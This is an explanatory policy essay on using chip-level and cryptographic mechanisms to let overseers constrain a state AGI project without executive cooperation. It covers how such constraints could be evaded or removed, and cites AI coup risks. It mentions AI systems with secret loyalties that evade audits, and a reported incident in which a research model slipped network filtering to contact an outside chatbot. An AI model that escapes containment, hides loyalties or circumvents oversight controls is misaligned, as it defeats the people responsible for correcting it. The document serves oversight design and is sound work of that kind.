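# Hardware and Cryptographic Enforcement of AI Oversight Without Executive Cooperation

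## Why overseers of a state AGI project might want technical constraints

A state AGI project is a government-run or government-controlled effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. In a constitutional system, it would answer to overseers such as a legislature, courts, auditors, and perhaps a board with its own statute. Those overseers would normally depend on the executive (the head of state or government and the agencies under that person's command) to report honestly and to stop the project when the overseers refuse permission. Several researchers have proposed building part of this control into the project's computing systems instead. In their designs, AI chips check whether their use follows the rules, a large training run needs cryptographic approval from several parties before it can start, and nobody can alter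 the logs unnoticed.

The United States, home to the leading AI companies, has not begun a state AGI project. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) described a policy that instead relies heavily on companies to police themselves, with voluntary reviews of new models at the Commerce Department and a White House task force given 120 days to do its work. The heads of those companies still decide which models to release, as Gibbons (2026) notes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*. But the idea of a state project has had official backers. Gibbons recalls that in 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended to Congress a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, and that in February 2025 the Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

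The term "state AGI project" has no settled practical meaning. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* describes a project that the US government initiates, that consolidates private AI resources such as computing power, and whose spending on computing reaches a share of national income similar to that of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme at its peak. Outright public ownership might not be necessary. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, notes that the Defense Production Act lets the president compel companies to accept defence contracts and control the distribution of scarce materials. A president might use it to monopolise the computing power needed for frontier training, though lawyers contest how far this could go without Congress or the courts. The essay *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize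 Them* proposes turning both companies into national laboratories under democratic control if they fail in the financial markets.

### How an executive can defeat its overseers

Most ways to evade an overseer are mundane, and many are legal. The simplest is to withhold information. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier AI models, but a month later it had still not published it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. By mid-October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, could not establish which models the framework covered or who had access to it. This is a mild case, since the framework concerns companies' models and not a government's own. An executive that withholds these rules would presumably be no more open about its own secret project.

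Classification makes it routine for the executive to withhold information from overseers. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, from the research organisation Forethought, notes that much military and intelligence activity is secret, that legislatures often lack the access and technical capacity to follow it, and that government contracts often forbid the AI supplier from retaining any data. Leaks are a poor substitute for official disclosure. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that the US Office of Special Counsel considers it "untested" whether whistleblower law protects staff who use an agency's internal dissent channel.

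Claims of urgency can make overseers feel unable to object even when they know exactly what the project is doing. A legislature cannot judge whether a deadline is justified unless it can check the intelligence behind it. Several Manhattan Project scientists later came to believe that wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress had driven much of the project's haste. Hastings-Woodhouse concludes that the people who assess a rival's progress should be separate from the people building the AGI, since the builders have a motive to exaggerate.

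An executive can also gain more influence over a watchdog. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reported that officials at the Commerce Department's AI standards centre, a nominally independent division, had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

Finally, the executive can ignore a refusal and proceed. Until now, the last obstacle has been people who would not cooperate. Forethought cites South Korea in 2024, where several military commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis. As AI systems replace officials and soldiers, fewer people remain who could refuse or delay an unlawful order. The best reason for interest in technical constraints is probably that this informal check, which has backed up the formal ones, may weaken just as the stakes rise.

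### A board with the power to say no

Hastings-Woodhouse offers the most detailed public design for overseeing a state AGI project. The proposal covers only how to reduce the danger if the United States centralises AGI development, and is neutral on whether it should.

The proposal centres on a civilian-led board of technical experts. An act of Congress would authorise it to approve or forbid training a large model at a new level of computing power, and using a model inside the project for certain kinds of research. Members would have the same access to data centres, information and staff as on-site contractors. The suggested pattern for appointments is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has up to five members. The president nominates them, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party.

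The board would review each frontier model before the main training run, after it, before anyone uses the model internally, and before the model gains access to further systems, data or computing power. At each checkpoint, the technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is acceptably safe. A supermajority of the board would have to approve that step. Between checkpoints, technical teams would report at regular intervals, whenever computing power grew by a set factor, and whenever a model showed a capability on a list agreed in advance.

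Hastings-Woodhouse also thinks the project may be able to train very advanced models before anyone can make a convincing safety case for them, and concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary. The board might therefore have to refuse permission repeatedly, at the moments when the executive most wanted to go on.

Precedents offer little reassurance that the refusals would hold. The Interim Committee of 1945, which advised the president on nuclear matters, had no binding powers. The Department of Energy must admit the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to the government's own weapons sites and respond to its recommendations, but may reject them. Hastings-Woodhouse finds the closest model for binding authority in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses commercial power plants and mostly regulates companies.

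The design for stopping a training run has a similar gap. Any member of the technical staff could trigger a first halt, longer pauses would need more senior approval, and the board would make the final decision on resuming. The president could also order an immediate halt. But the data centres would be air-gapped (cut off from outside networks for security), which rules out a remote shutdown device, so even the president's order would go through a designated person inside the project. If that person and the staff around them obeyed the executive instead of the board, the board would have a legal right but no way to enforce it.

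In another chapter, Hastings-Woodhouse describes a separate research effort, perhaps at one of the Department of Energy's national laboratories, to develop chips that enforce rules. The chips would help verify treaties with countries like China, but the proposal does not connect them to the board. This omission mostly fits the proposal's scope, which excludes the dangers of concentrated power and mainly covers haste and accidents under leaders willing to follow the law.

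### The argument from coups

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) starts from the possibility that the leadership is unwilling. It identifies three ways that AI surpassing the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategy and hacking could help one person or a small group seize power. An AI workforce could be openly loyal to a single leader, who would then no longer need soldiers and civil servants to cooperate. AI systems could have secret loyalties that tests fail to detect. A few officials could also gain exclusive access to the most capable systems by demanding it for security or productivity reasons.

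Centralising frontier development in a single project makes these risks worse. Nobody outside the project would know enough to check its models for secret loyalties, and its own audits would be unreliable, partly because the AI systems doing the auditing might be compromised too. Without competitors for customers, the project would have less reason to share its best models. If the whole government and military depended on it, a flaw or hidden loyalty in its systems would affect every part of both at once. An essay in Lawfare makes a broader objection to the Manhattan Project model, arguing that democracy depends on dispersing power and that secretive, centralised AGI development would concentrate it.

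Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that centralisation could also reduce racing between companies, free more money for safety work and make theft by foreign states harder. They advise against it unless other risks make it necessary, and say any centralised project should be made resistant to coups from the start. The institutional safeguards they list include oversight by legislative committees, courts and ideally allied governments, formal rules on what the AI may do, and a structure in which no official can take major decisions alone. They also want technical safeguards, including models trained to refuse help with a coup, audits for hidden loyalties, logs of internal use, review of all development code by more than one person, and a requirement that several people approve any access to a model without its guardrails. They say these measures must hold against even the most senior insiders.

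They then concede that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards on the way to seizing power. They give several reasons to have the safeguards anyway, but two of these reasons apply differently when the AI project belongs to the state.

There are two reasons to expect safeguards to help against people who might seize power, and the second applies much better to a state AGI project. The first is that removing some safeguards takes more than one party. A government that buys an AI system from a company, for example, cannot rewrite the company's terms of service. In a state project, though, the government may be customer, developer and owner of the data centre at the same time, and there may be no outside company left to insist on the contract. (Davidson and colleagues prefer public-private partnerships, which would preserve some of this protection, to nationalisation.) The second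 is that many people who might seize power are opportunists, who would act if they had the means but would not dismantle several defences to get them. A safeguard that a determined president could remove may therefore still stop a president who would rather not be seen removing it.

More than a year of further discussion does not seem to have produced a finished design. Forethought still wants someone to plan a government-led project that distributes power carefully and includes oversight that can work under classification. It expects that a government would set up such a project in response to a crisis, when governments tend to adopt whatever template already exists.

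### Where the technical ideas come from

Technical constraints seem to offer an oversight board a way to enforce its refusals when it has no other power to stop the project. The case for them depends on four premises, and the engineers who developed the ideas were mostly working on other problems.

In an influential early survey, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argued that AI can be governed well through computing hardware because it is physical, countable, hard to hide at scale, and made by a supply chain with very few firms at key steps. For remote enforcement, they gave an example from export controls in which a small processor on the chip would hold a signed digital certificate. A regulator would renew the certificate periodically, and the chip would slow down or stop if the certificate expired. They also sketched a scheme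 in which a large training run could start only after several parties approved it. They called these proposals highly speculative, left out many security details, and warned that technical enforcement could not work without ordinary enforcement.

Later work considered more purposes for technical constraints but did not quite address a state AGI project. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposed adding a second processor to each AI chip to check how the chip is used, with a protective casing around both, so that states and other actors could make commitments that outsiders can verify. Its companion, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), focuses on commitments made by AI developers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) catalogues 20 mechanisms for regulatory compliance and treaty verification. *Resourced Authority* (2026)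 applies signed computing licences to AI agents already in use.

In the export-control and regulatory versions of this design, the government is trusted and the party being constrained is someone else. In a state AGI project, the agency that renews the licence may report to the executive it is supposed to restrain. Treaty verification is a closer fit because the party under suspicion is a state. But the other parties to a treaty are also states, with their own intelligence services and armies, which a domestic oversight board lacks.

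Sastry and colleagues compare multi-party approval of training runs to permissive action links, the locks that require more than one authorised person to unlock a nuclear weapon. In the United States, however, the president alone decides whether to launch, as Gibbons notes. The locks guard against a rogue officer or a thief, but were never a check on the president.

### The basic tools

An AI chip is a processor built for training and running AI models, and a data centre is a building that supplies thousands of these chips with power, cooling and fast connections to one another. Their work is usually measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to notify the government before training a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Davidson and colleagues put the capacity of Nvidia's H100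 chip at 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and assume that 40% of it does useful work. At that rate, one chip would take nearly 4,000 years to reach the threshold, and 10,000 chips would take about 145 days. Frontier training therefore happens in large buildings that are hard to hide. Epoch AI estimates that a national project could carry out a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, which is 2,000 times the threshold.

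The cryptographic tools build on one another, starting with the hash. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different string, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. Davidson and colleagues suggest hashing a model's weights (the numbers produced by training that determine its behaviour) immediately after training and storing the result in several safe places, so that anyone who later recomputes the hash can tell whether somebody has tampered with the model. This check can detect tampering but not prevent it, and it doesn't show whether the model was sound to begin with.

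A key pair consists of two linked numbers, a private key that its owner keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have. Working out the private key from the public one is infeasible. For example, an oversight board could publish its public key in an official gazette and keep the private key on a device in its own safe.

The board can use the private key to make a digital signature, a string computed from the key and the hash of a message. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the signature was made with that private key and that the message has not changed since. If the board signs a permission for a run of up to 10²⁷ FLOP and somebody changes the 27 to 28, the signature no longer matches. But nobody can tell from the signature whether the keyholder signed freely or would have lost their post for refusing.

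In attestation, a device uses its own private key, usually embedded at manufacture, to sign statements about its identity, software and settings. An auditor could ask a chip for a signed hash of the software it started up with and compare this with the hash of the approved version. A device can attest only to what it can measure. *Resourced Authority* argues that a computing budget must therefore be set in units that hardware can meter, such as FLOP or running time, if compliance is to be attested.

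Confidential computing protects data while a program is using it. The processor runs the program in a sealed region and keeps its contents encrypted in memory, so even the machine's operator cannot read or alter the work through ordinary software. It also uses attestation to prove to outsiders which program is running there. A hospital can use this to analyse patient records on a rented server without the server's owner seeing them. An outside evaluator could similarly test a secret model in a government data centre, with the weights hidden from the evaluator and the test questions hidden from the government. This protection lasts only as long as the hardware withstands tampering by whoever possesses it.

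## What it means for oversight not to depend on the executive

Every oversight scheme needs some cooperation from the executive at the start, because in a state AGI project the people who buy the chips, install them and connect the power work for the executive. But once technical constraints are in place, an oversight board's refusal should hold even if the executive stops cooperating, or the board should at least find out that the executive has ignored it. Whether a particular device achieves this depends on whether it prevents forbidden actions or only records them, what happens when somebody tampers with it, and whether the executive minds being caught.

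### Recording an act and preventing it

A recording mechanism leaves evidence of what the project did, while a preventive mechanism stops the project from taking certain actions. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* compares one form of recording to an aircraft's black box. The chips would store logs of their work locally, and auditors would read them only after an incident. A preventive chip would not run a training job above a set size unless the model had passed certain safety checks.

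*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes two kinds of treaty that differ in how they are enforced. Under a verification-based agreement, chips produce evidence of compliance but block nothing. States that catch a violator retaliate by other means, probably including dropping the restrictions themselves. Under a ruleset-based agreement, the chips enforce the rules automatically and accept new rules only if all the parties, or a large fraction of them, have signed the change. No state can then abandon the agreement overnight. A state could still leave gradually by making chips without the mechanism, but the others would have time to react.

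Aarne and Petrie nevertheless think that a well-designed verification-based agreement would probably be more stable. If one state cheats, the other can abandon the restrictions immediately, so the cheater gains only a small lead. Under a ruleset, a state that secretly found a way around the mechanism could advance quickly while its rival's chips were still restricted.

This reasoning does not carry over to a legislature and its executive. A legislature has no AI project of its own to unlock, so it can't retaliate in kind, and it loses nothing if the restrictions on the executive's chips are hard to lift. Its usual responses are hearings, budget cuts, lawsuits and impeachment, which take weeks or months. Aarne and Petrie prefer a ruleset in one scenario, where briefly breaking the rules would bring a decisive advantage before anyone could respond. They find this implausible for now, because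 near-real-time verification would leave the violator perhaps only hours. But if overseers need three months to get a court ruling, the executive has that long to exploit a violation. Domestic oversight therefore needs prevention more than a treaty does.

Whether a reliable record is enough to let a court intervene depends on how long the act takes. 10,000 H100 chips need about 145 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, so a record from the first week could leave a court enough time to stop the training run. But someone copying a finished model's weights to an unmonitored machine may be done before anyone reads the log.

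A chip could block dangerous work on its own only if it had a program that could determine from technical data alone whether a computation was dangerous. Aarne and Petrie doubt that this is entirely feasible, because the harm often lies in what people do with the output. A chip might enforce a limit on the size of a training run, but it could hardly establish that a staff plan drafted by a model was meant for a coup. For such uses, overseers need records and people to read them.

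### Tamper-evident and tamper-responsive devices

Whoever has the chips can try to open them. Engineers tend to regard "tamper-proof" as only an aspiration, according to the encyclopedia entry *Tamper Evidence*. The entry describes a tamper-evident device as one built so that interference causes an irreversible physical change that a later audit can find. A tamper-responsive device reacts to the interference, for example by erasing its keys or disabling the chip.

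According to *Technical Options*, a tamper-evident casing is enough to verify what chips have already done, provided that nobody could open a large number of them unnoticed. To guarantee what chips will do in future, the casing has to disable the chip permanently before an attacker can get round the rules or extract the secret keys. With only a tamper-evident casing, an inspector who finds a broken seal knows not to trust that chip's records, but the owner can go on using the chip.

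A preventive mechanism in a merely tamper-evident casing is effective only to the extent that the owner wants to avoid being caught. Inspectors also need access to the site, which the executive controls in a state project and can refuse on grounds of secrecy. A tamper response needs no inspector. *Technical Options* also suggests that each chip could frequently send an "all OK" signal, so that investigators could follow up any chip that stopped sending it. In an air-gapped data centre, that signal would need an approved route out.

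*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that tamper evidence is the right standard for governance hardware. It uses the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model, whose inspectors check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. This standard seems sensible for treaties, where an inspector's finding can lead other states to act, but a legislature that received evidence of tampering by the executive could have no outside power to help it respond.

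### Covert and overt adversaries

The terms for the opponent come from cryptography, where researchers traditionally assumed either that the parties to a joint computation would follow the agreed steps or that they were malicious and might do anything. Aumann and Lindell, in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, added the intermediate case of a covert adversary, who may cheat in any way but does not want to be caught. *Data Traceability for Privacy Alignment* (2025) explains that full protection against malicious parties often requires resource-intensive tools. Against covert ones, a system only has to detect cheating with high probability, which is enough where exposure would seriously harm the cheater. An overt adversary is willing to break the rules openly.

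In an appendix to *Technical Options*, Petrie and Aarne apply these terms to AI chips. Under domestic oversight, the adversary is a company, which they treat as covert. Because of the risk of whistleblowers, the company would probably involve only a few trusted employees. They might buy information about a firmware flaw that gave them plausible deniability, or tamper with a small number of chips and report them "lost". The appendix cites the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which dozens of employees helped modify cars to pass tests they should have failed.

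Under treaty verification, the adversary is a state, but it would still be cheating covertly, since a state that violated the treaty openly would not need to be verified. It could put hundreds of specialists to work. It may also have helped design or manufacture the chips, which would give it a chance to plant weaknesses that are very hard to find.

Treaty enforcement is the only case in which the appendix considers a state that openly breaks its commitments. Such a state might assign thousands of experts to find a flaw and then exploit it across all its chips. An attacker may need to compromise only one chip to steal data, but might have to modify thousands or millions to escape a licensing scheme.

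An executive that defies its own legislature differs from a company under domestic regulation, even though both cases arise within one country. Companies fear the state, whereas the executive controls the police and the intelligence agencies. Its position more closely resembles that of a state bound by a treaty. The problem is like treaty verification while the executive hides a forbidden training run, and becomes more like treaty enforcement once it orders engineers to remove the constraint and openly defies the legislature.

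An executive that breaks domestic law may have more trouble finding thousands of willing experts than a government that breaks a treaty. The government can often count on its own officials, who may see the work as patriotic, but the executive has to ask engineers to do something their own courts might punish. This difference matters less if AI systems can do the engineering. However, the executive's lawyers may argue that emergency powers allow it to remove the constraint, and officials who would have refused an obviously unlawful order may accept that argument.

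### The argument in four premises

The case for resting oversight on technical constraints needs four premises:

1. The constraint works without anyone's compliance.
2. People whom the executive cannot command or replace hold the approvals and records.
3. The project cannot do its work on hardware that lacks the constraint.
4. The executive cannot remove the constraint before others notice and can respond.

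If all four premises are true, the chips will not carry out a forbidden run without approval, and the executive cannot get approval by giving an order. It also can't move the run to other machines, and if it attacks the constraint, others have time to intervene. If any one premise is false, the executive has a way to evade oversight.

A preventive mechanism works without anyone's compliance if the run stays blocked when everyone does nothing. A recording mechanism meets this condition only in part, because somebody has to hand over the record. In the flexHEG designs, which pair each AI chip with a processor that checks its use, Aarne and Petrie say that a chip's user would always know what they were being asked to verify and could refuse. They present this as a protection against surveillance, but it also means that an executive could withhold the evidence, unless the law treated missing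 evidence as a violation.

The premise about approvals and records concerns people and institutions more than cryptography. In a treaty, each state can guard its signing key on its own territory with its own forces, but domestic key-holders live under the government they are supposed to check. A president who can replace a key-holder with a friend does not need to forge a signature.

Aarne and Petrie warn that a state might secretly make chips without a built-in enforcement mechanism or stockpile ones that are legal to own. They note that no single state has a complete domestic supply chain for frontier chips, which makes secret manufacture harder. Chips that already exist are a more immediate problem. *Technical Options* estimates that chips with the mechanism would displace older ones in frontier development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work. During those years, an executive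 with the power to requisition data centres could train models on ordinary commercial chips.

The premise about removal requires that others notice the attempt and have both enough time and an effective way to respond. Hardware can help them notice, and it can give them more time if each chip is slow to modify. The response has to come from courts, legislators, officials, soldiers or voters.

### An executive that cheats in secret

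Suppose the board approves a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, and the executive secretly has some of the chips altered to train a much larger model. Technical constraints should work best in this case, because the scheme requires many chips, which makes it easier to detect.

Aarne and Petrie propose that testers examine a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. If somebody slips *n* compromised chips into production, the probability that at least one ends up in the sample is

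1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

The chance that testers find at least one compromised chip is 0.1% if there is only one, 63% if there are 1,000, and more than 99.99% if there are 10,000. An executive that needs thousands of altered chips for a secret training run would therefore face a large risk of being caught, while one that needs a single altered chip to extract a model would face almost none. The calculation assumes that testers recognise every compromised chip they examine and do not answer to the executive. It also covers only the factory, so overseers would need separate inspections to find chips altered later in the data centre.

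*Technical Options* suggests that auditors could periodically update the software that looks for violations and run it again on stored logs. An executive that fooled the auditors this year could then still be caught before leaving office if their methods improved.

A state can keep a secret better than Volkswagen could when it cheated on emissions tests, because a state can classify the work, vet the staff and prosecute people who talk. Even with identical chips, the executive branch may be much less likely to be caught than a company, and so less deterred.

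### An executive that openly orders the constraint removed

Suppose a president declares an emergency and orders the project's engineers to remove the constraint. Everyone already knows about the violation, so a mechanism that reveals it adds little beyond some evidence for a later trial. A design that is secure only against covert adversaries provides no other protection in this case.

A tamper-responsive chip is harder to defeat. Each failed attempt could destroy an expensive chip, so engineers would have to find a reliable method before they risked the rest. How long that would take depends on the chip's physical security, but a state with enough time and experts would probably succeed. It may be easier for the president to order the key-holders to sign instead. In that case the constraint can at best provide a delay, and only if the key-holders refuse.

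A delay is useful if someone acts during it. Legislatures are usually slow, but in December 2024 South Korea's National Assembly voted to lift martial law less than three hours after the president declared it. The vote ended the crisis because soldiers, officials and eventually the president acted on it. If they had ignored it, a chip that delayed the executive for another month would not have helped, because nobody would have been carrying out the assembly's decision.

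### A halt system that the project controls

A halt system can be fast, automatic and well engineered without giving outside overseers any power. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks model workloads across the company's research infrastructure and stops a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Model output also stops if the system goes down. The system is part of a wider set of defences that OpenAI described in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November 2026.

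An incident in September showed why speed and reliability matter. An internal research model found a gap in the network filtering and contacted an outside chatbot, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

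Cutting that delay to 35 seconds improves protection against accidents and misbehaving models, but it does not restrain the company's leadership, because OpenAI runs the system and decides whether to intervene. If a state AGI project installed the same system, its director could choose not to use it on a forbidden run, or could have engineers disconnect it without telling the board. The system would therefore meet neither the premise about who holds the approvals nor the one about removal. Outside overseers would still want the work to stop when the control system fails. For that feature to help them, the run would have to depend on a permission that they could withhold and the director could not replace.

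### How secure is secure enough

*Technical Options* considers a system secure enough if most actors in most circumstances would lose more than they gained by circumventing it, so the hardware need not be unbreakable. Its approach relies on inspections, intelligence work and incentives for whistleblowers as well as on the chips. It cites the Biological Weapons Convention as a precedent, arguing that impromptu inspections made it harder for the United States and the Soviet Union to violate the treaty secretly. This is a poor example because the convention has no routine inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for years after joining.

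The standard itself is reasonable, and a simple inequality shows where it applies. A calculating executive will break the rules if

*B* > *C* + *pL*

where *B* is the expected benefit, *C* is the cost of getting round the constraint (including the delay), *p* is the probability of detection, and *L* is the loss the executive would suffer if detected. Technical constraints can raise *C* and *p*. They have hardly any effect on *L*, which depends on what courts, legislators, voters and officials do.

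If the penalty for being caught (*L*) is large, a higher chance of detection (*p*) can deter an executive even when the constraint is easy to defeat. This applies to a leader who would lose an election or face prosecution over a secret training run, and probably to many of the opportunists Davidson and colleagues have in mind. For an executive that acts openly, *p* is already 1. If it also expects no punishment, *L* is close to zero and the only remaining deterrent is the work of removing the constraint, but a few months of engineering is little work for sole control of the most capable AI systems in the world.

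Aarne and Petrie reach a more hopeful result for treaties. In their simple model, each of two states values winning the AI race about 1.5 times as much as keeping the existing balance of power, and the first to defect has about a 75% chance of winning. A 10% chance of catastrophe could then keep both in the agreement. This result depends on both sides having something to lose from ending the agreement. A president who expects to be removed from office and put on trial may place almost no value on the existing balance, so the same risk of catastrophe might do very little to deter them.

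Against an executive of that kind, overseers can judge a constraint only by comparing the delay it causes with the time they need to respond. A constraint that takes a month to remove is secure enough if a court can rule, and others can enforce the ruling, within three weeks. If the case takes a year, the executive will have eleven months to use the unrestricted chips.

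## Chips that check and enforce rules on their own use

The most detailed public design for building such a constraint into AI chips is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. Dalrymple (2025), who conceived the idea, listed its requirements in the talk *flexHEG*. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* and its companion, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe the design in more detail. A guarantee processor checks each AI chip, a secure enclosure surrounds both, and encrypted links allow thousands of these devices to check a single large training run together.

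### The guarantee processor

An AI chip is too complicated for an outsider to audit fully, and its design is usually a trade secret. The guarantee processor can be much smaller and slower, so its makers could publish the entire design. Inspectors could then scan randomly chosen processors and compare them with the published design. *Technical Options* also suggests fitting three processors from different manufacturers, which would run the same instructions and act on the majority result. This would be useful in a state AGI project, where an agency under the executive might have commissioned one of the three.

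The guarantee processor could draw on the contents of the AI chip's memory, the instructions the chip receives, its traffic with other chips, its internal counters and its power consumption. Someone might be able to falsify any one of these, but keeping them all consistent would be much harder. In the version that Petrie and Aarne most want researchers to develop, the project's software reports each operation as the chip performs it, and the guarantee processor repeats a random sample to see whether the results match. They would like it to have about 1/192 of the computing power of Nvidia's Blackwell chip, enough to check one of that chip's 192 processing units.

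The guarantee processor's position matters as much as its power. If it sits in a spare slot in the server, it can only read the data that reaches it, and an attacker may be able to feed it false readings. The designers therefore prefer an interlock, a component on the data path that everything entering or leaving the AI chip must pass through. An interlock can block data as well as read it. It can also treat the AI chip as a black box, so the chip's maker has to share fewer secrets.

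However, an interlock has to keep up with the traffic, which is heavier the closer the interlock is to the chip. Nvidia's H100 exchanges about 3,000 gigabytes per second with its memory, 900 with neighbouring chips over a connection called NVLink, and 128 with the wider network. *Technical Options* estimates that encrypting these flows would take roughly 11%, 3% and 0.5% of the chip's computing power.

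Petrie and Aarne's preferred compromise is the network interface controller, the card that connects a server to the rest of the data centre. Companies other than the chip's maker can supply this card, and Amazon already uses its own version as a security boundary. But chips in the same rack also exchange data over NVLink, which bypasses the card. To make up for this, the card could read the chips' memory directly, although a sophisticated attacker might be able to falsify those readings.

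### The enclosure and what happens when someone opens it

The enclosure's walls could contain a fine conductive mesh. Cutting or drilling through the mesh changes its electrical properties, which sensors inside detect. A battery keeps the sensors working when the power is off. When the device detects tampering, it erases its secrets, including the private key it uses to sign statements, so nobody can use a compromised chip to produce false evidence of compliance.

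The tamper response can also disable the chip permanently, for example by blowing many microscopic fuses. Dalrymple says a flexHEG under physical attack should "fail bricked". The designers keep the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. Otherwise a foreign state that broke into the guarantee processors might destroy all of a project's chips at once, and few governments would install hardware with that weakness.

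Sealing a chip against attackers seems harder than making it destroy itself on demand. A talk at BSides Las Vegas (2025), a security conference, described developing and testing a self-destruct mechanism for a GPU (the most common type of AI chip) using commercially available products. A sealed enclosure, however, has to let out the chip's heat, up to 1,200 watts for a Blackwell chip, without giving an attacker a way in.

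Repairs are another problem. *Technical Options* reports that Meta's Llama 3 training run on 16,000 H100s had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and that confirmed hardware faults caused 78% of the unexpected ones. If technicians can open the enclosures, they can use a repair as cover for tampering, but if they can't, every failed chip is lost. Putting many chips in one enclosure with some spares would make failures easier to tolerate, but an attacker who got past one enclosure would reach every chip inside.

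IBM and Private Machines already sell four devices with the highest US government rating for tamper-responsive cryptographic hardware. Nobody has publicly broken them, though Petrie and Aarne think a state probably could. The devices protect small cryptographic processors, so engineers would have to adapt the technology to the size and heat of AI chips.

### Encrypted links between devices

A frontier training run uses thousands of chips, and each of them on its own appears to be doing ordinary matrix multiplication. To check a rule about the whole run, the guarantee processors need to know which chips are working together. *Technical Options* describes a procedure for setting up a cluster:

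1. The operator declares which devices will send data to which others.
2. Each guarantee processor obtains the public keys of the devices it will send to. It either requests them from an outside governance system, which can approve or refuse, or finds them in a local table.
3. It generates a random session key for its outgoing data, encrypts that key so that only the approved devices can read it, and sends it to them.
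4. The receiving devices decrypt the session key and use it to read the data that follows.

A chip outside the declared group never gets a session key, so nobody can secretly add chips to the cluster. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that regulators could use the same encryption to limit how many chips can work together.

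For a state AGI project, the choice in the second step matters most. A local table lets the project form any cluster without telling anyone. With an outside governance system, an oversight board could see the size of each cluster before work starts and refuse any it had not approved. That would require some connection to an air-gapped data centre. Dalrymple proposes a data diode, a link that can physically carry data in only one direction, so that approvals and new rules can enter while nothing leaves. But the board would then need another way to learn about each proposed cluster.

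### Counting the operations behind a model

A limit on training computation is the simplest rule that an oversight board might want to enforce, but ordinary accounting makes it easy to cheat. A developer could claim that 80% of a data centre is serving users and 20% is training, when all of it is being used for one training run. It could also report the stages of one large run as several unrelated smaller runs. The flexHEG design tries to prevent both by attaching a log to the data itself, recording the operations that could have contributed to each result.

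Each device starts a session with a new identification number and a count of zero. Whenever it sends data to another device, it sends its log first. The log lists every source separately to avoid counting operations twice. *Technical Options* gives an example in which chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each chip kept only a single total, B would report 3,000, and A would add its own 2,000 to get 5,000, counting those operations twice.

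With separate entries, B returns a log showing 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B. Chip A already has an entry for itself, so it adds only the entry for B and gets the correct total of 3,000. In general, when a device receives a log, it updates its own count *c* for each source *s* to the higher of the two values:

*c*(*s*) = max(*c*(*s*) in its own log, *c*(*s*) in the received log)

The total is the sum of *c*(*s*) over all sources. Taking the higher value is safe because a source's count can only go up during a session. The log for a cluster of a million chips would take about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that chips routinely exchange. By contrast, a record of every operation on 100,000 chips would grow by about a gigabyte per second.

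Data from outside the cluster could defeat this count. Someone might save a partly trained model and later load it as if it were new training data with no computation behind it. To prevent this, the designers suggest that the devices accept data only if an auditor has inspected it and signed its hash, or if someone registered its hash long enough ago. Small amounts could enter without either check, but the devices would log them so that a large total would not go unnoticed.

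Petrie and Aarne illustrate the delay with a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP per run and a three-month wait before a new run can use the results of the last one. They calculate that reaching 10²⁷ FLOP would take 10 restarts and at least 30 months. Ten runs have only nine gaps between them, so the waits total 27 months, plus training time. At the rate used earlier for the H100, 100,000 chips would need about two weeks per run, for a total of nearly 32 months. The same chips would reach 10²⁷ FLOP in less than five months without the cap.

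A delay of more than two years would give overseers time for a court case and, in the United States, at least one congressional election. This makes a FLOP cap one of the more promising constraints on a state AGI project, provided that the chips count accurately. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares three ways to count operations. The cheapest uses counters that the H100 already has, but these are for debugging and are accessible through the chip's firmware. Another scatters thousands of tiny security blocks across the chip, which gives redundancy but leaves each block exposed. The third is the enclosed guarantee processor, which is easier to protect but creates a single point of failure. The paper recommends existing counters for domestic regulation where companies cooperate, and enclosed processors for treaties. Enclosed processors are also needed when the executive does not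 cooperate.

Even an accurate count measures only computation, and a model's capability can grow with little additional computation. The same paper notes that fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to new tasks, typically takes less than 1% of the original training computation. Developers can also train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, or let a model use more computation on each answer. As training methods become more efficient, a fixed cap permits more capable models every year. An oversight board would have to keep lowering the cap, against the wishes of the people running the project.

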